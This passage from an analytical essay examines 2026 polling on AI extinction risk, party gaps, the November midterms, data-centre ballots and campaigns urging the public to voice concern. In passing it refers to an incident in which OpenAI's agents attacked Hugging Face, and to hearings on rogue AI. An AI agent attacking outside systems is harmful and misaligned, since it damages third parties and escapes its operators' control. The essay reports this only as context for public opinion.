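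Anyone who claims there was a plot to help the biggest companies also has to explain why the plotters would have chosen a man who called two of those companies irresponsible and raised the idea of banning improvements to their products. The financial links do matter for judging social proof, because the first three endorsements came from organizations with shared donors and similar aims and were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed.

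Several factors could together explain the 28-fold gap in the number of views between Coxon and Leike. If recent events, the message, Coxon's position, Hubinger's reply and the network of advocates multiplied one another's effects, each would need to increase the number of views by a factor of slightly less than two. Luck may also have contributed. In Granovetter's model, one crowd can produce a single rioter while an almost identical crowd produces a hundred. Four resignations are too few to show which differences mattered.

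### What changed after the resignation

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the response a preference cascade that had been building since the Hugging Face breach and tipped over when Coxon resigned. In Kuran's theory, a cascade can change what people say in public without much change in what they privately believe. The news may instead have changed people's minds about the danger, or made them pay more attention to a danger they already believed in.

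A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September might seem to show changed minds. In The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% of American adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error for each poll was about 3 points, but the margin for the change between two polls is larger because both contain sampling error. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the sample sizes, the 95% margin on the change is

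1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's had as many, the margin of error on the change is 3.8 points, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Even if opinion hadn't moved, two polls of this size would differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight. Each poll would need about 4,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of 3 points. Also, the question was about AI's present effect on society, and someone could be certain that AI will cause a catastrophe and still think its effects so far are good.

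A later poll comes closer to measuring belief in AI risk. In early October, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The October poll included 3,526 voters. If the 2025 poll included a similar number, the margin of error on the change would be about 2.3 points, so a large rise would have been hard to miss. Among all adults, the figure in August 2025 was 58%, according to in.gr's *Οι Αμερικανοί ανησυχούν ότι η ΑΙ φέρνει ανεργία και πολιτικό χάος* (2025). Two weeks after Hinton's departure from Google became public, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported almost the same result from a differently worded question.

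The share of Americans who think AI could threaten humanity seems to have stayed around 60% for more than three years, through the incidents and warnings. But a yes-or-no question can miss changes in how strongly people believe something. A voter whose estimate of the danger rose from 2% to 20% might well have said in both years that AI *could* put humankind at risk. Comparing August 2025 with October 2026 would also miss any dip in between.

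Opinion had turned against AI before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported this in July. The September figure from Reuters/Ipsos may just continue that trend.

The evidence for a change in attention is better. In the September poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, whereas most of Engagious's participants in August had missed the breach. The contrast is large, although these were different stories and people may exaggerate how closely they follow the news. The pollster David Shor, in a post that thezvi quotes without a date, said that the salience of AI had risen as much in the past week as in the whole of the previous year. According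 to a March summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026), Shor had already reported that concern about AI had increased more than concern about any other issue he tracked.

Shor's comparison describes the size of a change, so it can sound dramatic even if the resulting level is low. It would be accurate, for example, if the share of voters naming AI as a top concern had risen from 4% to 6% over a year and then to 8% in the next week. Asked where AI now ranked, Shor said 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly tied with crime. He also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, which is close to the Reuters/Ipsos figure. Mowshowitz acknowledges that salience remained low, and doubts that the full shift against AI in the polls he quotes would remain after adjusting for low salience.

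A preference cascade is supposed to make people more willing to speak. The general public had less unspoken worry to voice, because people had been telling pollsters about their worry for years, and in 2023 they had overestimated how many others expected extinction soon. The theory fits politicians better. In 2025, members of Congress praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book privately but would not endorse it. After Coxon's thread, Van Hollen and Deluzio publicly warned of the danger, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the thread "scary as hell". Soares said he had planned to meet one representative in Washington, but about six came through the room asking urgent questions.

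The writer Claire Berlinski, commenting on Josh of Arc's article, had dismissed the affair as "a minor social media brouhaha" that would have no effect in Congress. Senators did hold a hearing on rogue AI, but by early October Congress had passed nothing. Lambert suspects that some politicians were just joining a popular cause. If so, people who had once hidden their worry were joined by others exaggerating theirs. Hiding worry and exaggerating it are both preference falsification, and observers can't tell the two groups apart.

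At AI companies, Coxon and Hubinger said openly what Coxon claimed many others said in private, and more people followed. Robert O'Callahan left Google because he thought AI was progressing too fast, and Mowshowitz reports David Robinson's resignation in *AI #189*. But people in the industry had already voiced such concerns publicly. Altman and Amodei had signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, and more than 1,100 employees had signed the July letter about the pace of development. Palisade Research released interviews with people from AI companies about existential risk, and most of those who gave their views were former employees. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current staff. If he is right, a good deal of preference falsification continued after the supposed cascade.

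He also doesn't count how many employees spoke out before and after 8 September, and a blogger looking for signs of a cascade will notice each new resignation. A better test would combine a weekly count of employees' public statements with an anonymous survey of what they believe. If statements rose but private worry didn't, that would support Kuran's account. If both rose together, the employees were probably reacting to the same news.

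Coxon's resignation coincided with a lot of other AI news. In the week before it, OpenAI told journalists that its latest model amounted to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans across a wide range of tasks. On the day of the thread, people on X were already excited by reports that an OpenAI model had solved a famous mathematical problem about how fluids move, though it turned out to have solved only a limited version. Joe Rogan's podcast interview with Kokotajlo came out the same day. Over the next two weeks, Amodei published his essay, rival executives publicly agreed with him, Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill, and there was more campaigning over data centres ahead of the November elections. The August and September polls were taken before and after all these events, so they can't show what effect any one of them had.

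Opponents of AI regulation responded by attacking effective altruism and people connected with it. Mowshowitz sees this as an attempt to stop the cascade by persuading one side of politics that concern about AI belongs to the other. In Kuran's terms, it would increase the social penalty for speaking up for some people and reduce it for others.

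## Autumn 2026: widespread worry, lower priority and a party gap

Several national pollsters asked Americans about AI in the weeks after Coxon's resignation, and the share who seemed to fear for humanity's survival ranged from about a quarter to almost three quarters.

The lowest figure comes from a poll that the political magazine The Argument ran before the summer's incidents, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The highest is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Politico's poll, which ended a week after Coxon's thread, falls in between. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks its results down by 2024 vote.

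Other pollsters asked about related worries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers AI that harms people by acting on its own, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers the speed of development. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carries ABC News's report on a poll in which extinction was one of several possible risks. The table uses the wording in these reports, which shorten some of the questions.

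| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico and Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
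| Reuters and Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | October | Adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
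| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, with half asked some questions | How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% high |

### Why the figures can all be right

People can worry about a danger without thinking it is likely. For example, someone who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% could consistently tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned and Politico that the risk is moderate. She would also tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely, and she might well not call the risk high.

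The results fit this explanation quite well. In the polls, 73% were concerned, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 37% saw at least a significant one, 33% called the risk high and 27% thought extinction likely. We would expect this pattern if opinion was much the same across the polls but the questions set different thresholds. The difference between 27% in June and 33% in October doesn't show that belief in extinction rose, because the questions differed and The Argument polled registered voters rather than all adults.

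The questions also cover different dangers. People could threaten human survival by using AI as a weapon, even if no one lost control of it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News asked about harm to people, which needn't mean extinction. Someone may also think AI is developing too fast because of its effects on jobs or schools.

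Headlines tend to omit these distinctions. Politico summarized its poll as showing that 63% of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity one day, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That total combines people who were almost certain of disaster with people who saw a moderate risk. The subheading of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk", although only 26% had chosen that answer. The Russian news agency Interfax reported the remaining answers: 15% thought the risk very small, 7% saw none and 15% couldn't say. People mostly learn what the public thinks from reports like these, so an imprecise headline can distort their second-order beliefs even if the poll is sound.

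### What had already changed before September

Answers to a question repeated by the same pollster are better evidence of change than comparisons between pollsters. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 55% in March 2026. The figure was 53% in September.

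If each poll had the March poll's margin of error of 3.3 points, the margin on the change between any two would be about 4.7 points. So the 11-point rise before March was probably real, but the two-point fall afterwards could easily be noise. On this question, Americans' views of AI had worsened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned, and those events made no visible difference.

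Over the same 11 months, the share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who thought it would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. People were also using AI more, with 51% having used it to research something they were curious about, up from 37%. Their growing dislike may have come partly from their own experience, though the poll can't separate that from the influence of news or friends.

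The share of people who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2025 and then rose, which places the recent increase in roughly the same period. The Pew Research Center has tracked for longer whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and was 50% in 2025. Together, the three series suggest that opinion worsened in 2023 and again between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

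None of these three questions is about catastrophe. The closest thing to a long series on extinction comes from YouGov (2023). That April, it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question in November, 43% were. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used almost the same wording.

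If the surveys are comparable, concern about extinction fell by ten points in about 20 months, even though scientists and executives kept issuing warnings. This counts against the view that public worry, once started, keeps growing on its own. Many people were probably reacting to the burst of news in spring 2023 and then stopped thinking about it.

Concern seems to have recovered since. By September 2026 it stood at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives, so the total had probably passed its 2023 level unless moderates had become much less worried. Some of this increase may have happened that month. YouGov titled its report on a poll of 18–21 September for The Economist *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. But answers to the Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control barely changed between August 2025 and October 2026. The warnings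 of September probably made people somewhat more worried about extinction, but the polls don't show a large jump.

### Why worry doesn't become a priority

Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 27% who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely to name it than other voters. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out, so only about 2% thought extinction was likely and named AI. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction was likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 of 73 percentage points). Both figures are approximate because the poll results are rounded.

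The magazine's headline claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong. A voter who can pick only two issues may care a great deal about a third. When AP-NORC asked about AI without making people choose between issues, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people can give that answer without ranking AI above other issues.

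Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks people can expect extinction and still put other issues first because the danger stays theoretical until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Other polls support this. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. In October, 57% told ABC News and its partners that AI was bad for society, while 49% said it was bad for them personally. *What does the public think about AI*, an older overview of surveys, found a similar gap in views about work in North America and Europe.

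Jain compares this to the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but he says they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If he is right, a catastrophe scenario could go from low to high priority very quickly, but probably only after something had gone badly wrong. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worried that it would take a crisis.

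People may also think they can do nothing about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* in an Associated Press interview and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In May, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). In October, 49% told ABC News and its partners that they trusted neither party to handle AI, which gives them little reason to choose between the parties on this issue.

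Another possibility is that many people don't firmly believe what they told The Argument. Someone who has never thought much about extinction may choose "likely" because it sounds sensible, or to express a general dislike of AI. I find this fairly convincing, because if people firmly believed that AI will probably cause human extinction, their priorities ought to differ by more than two percentage points. But people who believe it and feel helpless would give the same answers.

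Finally, people have many other concerns, some of which involve AI. A man who fears that AI will take his job may name the economy as his top issue, and a woman who objects to a data centre may name the cost of electricity, so neither would count towards the 6%. Extinction was also well down the list of AI risks in the ABC poll, in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. When YouGov asked in August 2025 for up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, 55% picked nuclear war and 34% climate change.

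A pollster could find out which explanation matters most by asking a few more questions of the people who say extinction is likely. If they see the danger as distant, they should give late dates for it, and if they feel helpless, they should say that nothing can prevent it. If they were never sure, they should give low numbers when asked for a percentage. If competition from other issues explains the low ranking, many more people should name AI when they can name five issues instead of two.

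The answers would also show what social influence could achieve. Learning that most of their neighbours are worried might help people who feel helpless, because it makes collective action look possible, but it would make little difference to someone who doesn't expect the danger until 2070.

### A party gap opens

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share of liberals had risen to 61%, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error on the change would be about 8 points even if each survey had included only 300 liberals.

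The table shows the gap between the two sides on several questions. The sides are liberals and conservatives for YouGov's extinction question, people grouped by their 2024 vote for Politico's poll, and Democrats and Republicans for the other rows.

| Question | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 (YouGov) | 42% | 45% | −3 |
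| At least somewhat concerned about AI, March 2026 (Quinnipiac University) | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| Very concerned about AI, March 2026 (Quinnipiac University) | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, September 2026 (Interfax) | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, September 2026 (YouGov) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| AI risks are very serious, September 2026 (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
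| AI is developing too fast, October 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| High risk of extinction, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The size of a gap depends partly on which answers a pollster counts. Quinnipiac's gaps of 11 and 21 points come from the same people answering the same question. If worry follows a bell curve of the same width in each party, both gaps imply that the average Democrat is about half a standard deviation more worried than the average Republican. The 11-point gap, for "at least somewhat concerned", is smaller because large majorities of both parties give that answer. On the same assumption, Politico's 9-point gap corresponds to only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so its two groups were closer together than Quinnipiac's.

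Both parties include worried and unworried people. In Politico's poll, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS News found that views on AI acting by itself to harm people didn't closely follow party. In a study by Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on reasoning and behaviour, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Sex, spirituality, politics and the other traits in the study's statistical model together accounted for only 8% of the differences in people's concern.

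### Is Trump the reason?

The obvious explanation for the gap is an elite cue from President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and resisted slowing its development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. If Republicans believe him, they should have become less worried, or at least not become more worried when other people did. Conservatives in YouGov's figures fit this pattern.

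In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. MAGA Republicans were also the group most in favour of new data centres, at 53%, compared with 30% of the public. But they approve of most things Trump does, so their approval doesn't show that he changed their minds about AI.

Explanations that rely on what Trump said in September have a timing problem, because Democrats were already much more likely than Republicans to be very concerned in March. He had favoured fast development since returning to office in January 2025, so his earlier statements could have contributed, but so could anything else that happened in the 14 months between then and March.

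Many Republicans also disagree with Trump. In Politico's poll, 44% of those who had voted Republican wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted to continue. In October, 54% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 58% opposed a new data centre in their community, although Trump had strongly promoted data centres. His influence may be weaker on questions about a local building than on questions about something people can't observe, such as the chance of extinction.

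Republicans also hear cues from Josh Hawley, Ron DeSantis and Steve Bannon, who have all called for limits on AI. On 15 September, Bannon and Bernie Sanders were the main speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. A Republican who wants regulation may be following one of these Republicans instead of Trump, or may have made up her own mind. Because prominent Republicans disagree about regulation, the theory of elite cues can explain almost any answer unless a researcher knows which cue each person heard.

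The change among liberals is harder to explain. They may have followed politicians they like, such as Sanders, or reacted against one they dislike. They may also worry more about powerful technology when they distrust the government in charge of it. A Democrat was president in 2023, when liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned. By May 2026, Democrats generally doubted that government policy would keep AI use appropriate, while Republicans were divided.

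Liberals have also turned against AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. According to Common Dreams, an Associated Press poll found that about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. People who come to dislike a technology for one reason tend to rate its other dangers higher too. This would lead liberals to rate the risk of extinction higher even if nobody they trusted had mentioned it.

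There seems to be no published experiment on party cues about AI risk, but experiments on other subjects suggest what to expect. In 2019 Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope reported that Republicans became more favourable to both conservative and liberal policies when they learned that Trump supported them. In 2023 Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand found that arguments on 24 issues persuaded partisans about as much whether or not they also learned that their party's leader disagreed. So leaders can influence their followers, but those followers can still be persuaded by arguments against the leader's position.

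A similar experiment on AI would be easy to run without deceiving anyone. A researcher could tell one random group of Republicans that Trump calls the warnings a hoax, tell another that Hawley wants regulation, and tell a third neither. All three groups would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe and say whether they wanted regulation. To explain the past change, researchers would also need surveys that followed the same people from 2025 to 2026. These could show whether Republicans who approved of Trump became less worried or whether less worried people came to approve of him.

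### Britain and other countries

Britain offers a partial check on these explanations. A report on the British Social Attitudes survey by NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views tended to see more benefit in a range of uses of AI than people with left-wing views. Distrust of a right-wing government can't explain why people on the left saw less benefit in AI, because Britain had a Labour government that wanted wider use of it. The influence of American politicians is also an unlikely explanation, since few British voters take their cues from them.

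This suggests that part of the American gap might have appeared under another president. People on the left may be more suspicious of large companies or more worried about inequality. But the British questions were about everyday uses of AI, such as in public services, rather than catastrophe.

Public worry also seems to have risen in Britain after the warnings of September 2026. A YouGov report on a week of such warnings is titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. If the increase was real, American party politics can't have caused most of it.

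Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, compared with 50% in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea. Since people in all these countries can read about the same technology and the same expert warnings, differences this large probably come from local conditions, such as trust in government, experience with technology companies and what people around them say. Social influence could therefore explain much of the variation, though the survey didn't measure it. The question also didn't mention extinction, so the ranking of countries might be different for AI risk.

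### What people think others think

Surprisingly, given the number of polls, none in the table seems to have measured second-order beliefs (what people think others believe). Elsey and Moss found in 2023 that people tended to overestimate how many Americans expected extinction within ten years. That result may not hold for 2026, and it covers only a view that few people held.

People are more likely to make the opposite mistake, underestimating support, about views that most people hold. In 2022 the psychologist Gregg Sparkman and two colleagues reported that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, while people guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Pollsters had published similar figures for years, so people can remain badly wrong about public opinion even when the results are easy to find. Many supporters of AI regulation may also not realize how common their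 view is. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

There also seems to be no regular measure of how often Americans talk about AI risk with friends and family. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities have asked about conversations on global warming for well over a decade, and their question could be adapted to AI by changing only the topic. Most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the calls for a slowdown, but people can follow news without discussing it.

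Without these measures, nobody can say how much of the worry in autumn 2026 passed from person to person. If it spread through conversation, people who talked about AI more often should have become worried afterwards, and those who heard about it from several friends should have changed more than those who heard from one. National percentages can't show whether either of these happened.

### The November elections

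The midterm elections on 3 November were the first national test of whether worry about AI affects votes. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. That fits the idea that AI money had become a liability, but it was a good year for Democrats generally, and candidates who lost with AI money might also have lost without it.

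AI was a minor reason for people's votes. It came last in a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, at 1% of what drove people's votes, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Voters in the CBS News exit poll (2026) named the economy as the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy.

In the same exit poll, data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This need not contradict Cygnal's 1%, because a voter can have many major factors but only one main reason, and data centres are only one part of what people mean by AI.

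Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. By Mills's count, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) less precisely states that voters approved limits on construction in 40 cases. The contests took place where data centres were already controversial, so the results can't be generalised to the whole country, though national polls also found majorities against building one nearby.

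Counting these votes as votes about AI risk would be a bigger mistake. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in the Talking Points Memo article, 65% opposed data centre construction in their communities. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and even they may not have been thinking of a catastrophe.

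Attitudes to AI may still have influenced how people saw data centres. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose having a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought public warnings from AI executives had reinforced people's anxieties, though nobody appears to have measured how much.

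Opposition to data centres may have helped Democrats, but the evidence is only a correlation. In the August survey, 48% of opponents planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. An association remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have adopted that position because they already liked the candidate. In the exit poll, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

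Politicians seem to have reacted to what they thought voters wanted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, took their growing scepticism as a sign of growing public resistance, but acknowledged he hadn't seen either governor's private polling.

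When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So politicians who regulate AI may meet little resistance from voters. But if AI decides only 1% of votes, they can't expect to gain many votes by regulating it.

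## October to December 2026: asking ordinary people to speak up

By autumn 2026, many people were worried about AI but few did anything about it, so several groups asked members of the public to spread the message themselves. 80,000 Hours, the career advice organization, argued in December that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already thought AI was advancing dangerously fast but didn't yet treat it as extremely important, and that governments would act very differently if voters did. Humans in Control, a cross-partisan grassroots group, also sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. On this view, people can help just by letting others see that they are worried.

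### A pledge, an advertisement and some advice

The Team Human campaign launched on 3 October. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says more than 60 creators lead it, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. Visitors to the website can sign a two-sentence statement that AI is moving faster than our ability to control it and that the world should slow it down through international agreements. The Center supports the campaign and has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

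The campaign therefore works only if viewers trust a creator enough to sign, lawmakers learn from the signatures that voters care, and enough lawmakers respond by seeking a treaty. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* states the second assumption: "governments won't act without seeing how much the public cares." The same website cites a poll in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers can read that poll too, so the signatures must also show that people care enough to act, and typing in a name and an email address is weak evidence of that.

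The signatures also don't show what people are worried about. On the website, the creator of Joseph's Machines says he signed because of the attack on Hugging Face. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and worries about critical thinking, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight AI misinformation. A lawmaker who assumed everyone signed because they feared losing control of AI would be wrong about at least two of these three.

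In November MIRI and the advertising agency Don't Panic released a video called "Do not accept", which they planned to show in cinemas alongside outdoor advertisements in New York. MIRI's chief executive said the public had never agreed to the risks of superintelligence and should be able to see them and say no. The campaign relies on viewers to connect superintelligence with the loss of everything they love, object to companies imposing that risk on them, and look for a way to refuse.

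On LessWrong, rcc (2026) doubted the first of these steps in *rcc's Shortform*, complaining that neither the video nor the website defined superintelligence, and that viewers might confuse it with President Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. rcc also said that the video made extinction feel terrible, which most people already believe it is, but didn't link extinction to AI or explain why superintelligence would threaten anyone. Caleb Biddulph replied that films such as *The Terminator* had already made the link, and that many people respond better to emotion first and arguments later. rcc didn't object to emotion, but thought the public's idea of present-day AI came from bad helpdesk chatbots, which makes *The Terminator* seem far-fetched.

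Existing experiments don't settle this dispute. The frightening article in Johanna's Oxford experiment raised perceived risk, but it explained how AI could cause a catastrophe. Another commenter, Seth Herd, defended the advertisement for a different reason, saying that a lack of advertisements suggests very few people care. If he is right, even a poorly argued advertisement can provide social proof, although viewers may conclude only that somebody had money to spend. MIRI could test this by showing the video in randomly chosen cinemas and surveying audiences in those cinemas and in others.

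ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises supporters to listen first, start from what already matters to the other person, avoid jargon and admit uncertainty. It suggests comparing AI with bridges or aircraft, which engineers must show to be safe. ControlAI assumes that a friend who sees AI risk as an ordinary safety problem will take it seriously and then do something about it.

Some of the guide's advice may work against the rest. The guide recommends quoting Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, but conservatives in Engagious's focus groups found executives' warnings unconvincing. It also teaches a "bridging technique" of acknowledging an objection and then steering back to the core message. Politicians do this in interviews, and a friend may notice that the speaker was listening only to set up a pitch.

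80,000 Hours mainly asked people to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about their concerns, post their views repeatedly on social media, and write to, call or visit their representatives. It reasoned that people learn which opinions are sensible from smart people they trust, that opinions spread through social networks to people with power, and that politicians dread being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. It also said that attitudes had already shifted hugely in a cascade as more people spoke up. The polls give better evidence that attention rose than that beliefs changed in a cascade.

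### Long conversations with strangers

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla have produced some of the best evidence on whether a single conversation can change someone's mind. Their work began with a 2014 study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green in the journal *Science*, which reported that short talks with gay canvassers had lastingly changed voters' views on same-sex marriage. When Broockman and Kalla tried to do something similar, they found irregularities in LaCour's data, and *Science* retracted the article in 2015.

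They published a real test the next year. In Miami, researchers mailed voters invitations to take surveys that seemed unrelated to any campaign. They then randomly assigned those who accepted to a visit about either prejudice against transgender people or recycling, and 501 people came to the door. The 56 canvassers spent about ten minutes on each conversation about prejudice. They asked voters to recall a time when somebody had judged them for being different, and to consider whether a transgender person might feel the same.

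These conversations reduced prejudice by more than the fall in Americans' anti-gay prejudice between 1998 and 2012, and the effect lasted at least three months. Canvassers succeeded whether or not they were transgender themselves. The design also avoids two problems in the AI studies by Georgiadis and by Kestin and Soares. People who answered the door for the recycling visits served as a comparison group, and because the surveys were separate from the visits, voters had little reason to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

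In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places. In one, canvassers who only gave arguments for including unauthorized immigrants had no effect. Canvassers who also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the shift lasted at least four months. If half of a population supports a policy, a shift that size would win over about three people in every hundred.

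Ordinary campaigning is less effective. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on advertising and personal contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Campaigns that contacted people long before an election sometimes changed their preferences, but those effects faded before people voted.

None of this research was about AI, and the differences could help or hurt advocates. Voters in a general election have party loyalties that make them hard to persuade, whereas many people have barely thought about AI risk, so arguments may work better on them. The Zurich headlines raised concern about catastrophe without using personal stories. But the Miami conversations worked by reminding people of something they had felt themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. People could recall a time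 when a company or machine failed them, but that might make them distrust technology in general without making them expect it to escape human control.

Volunteers may also have trouble copying the method. Broockman and Kalla's canvassers had training and a script, and would probably never see the voters again. A volunteer who tells an old friend that everyone might die may get sympathy for her anxiety instead of a discussion of AI. ControlAI gives the better advice on listening, and 80,000 Hours comes closest to an exchange of stories when it suggests that volunteers tell people how their own thinking has changed.

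### Messages between friends

Researchers have also tested friends as messengers, but mostly by measuring whether people vote. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote that included the faces of friends who had clicked to say they had voted. About 600,000 users saw the reminder without the faces, and a similar number saw nothing. Robert Bond and colleagues checked public voting records and found that the reminder with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no reminder, or about four extra voters per thousand people. The reminder without faces had no detectable effect. People whose close friends saw the reminder with faces were also slightly more likely to vote, and most of the extra votes came from this indirect effect.

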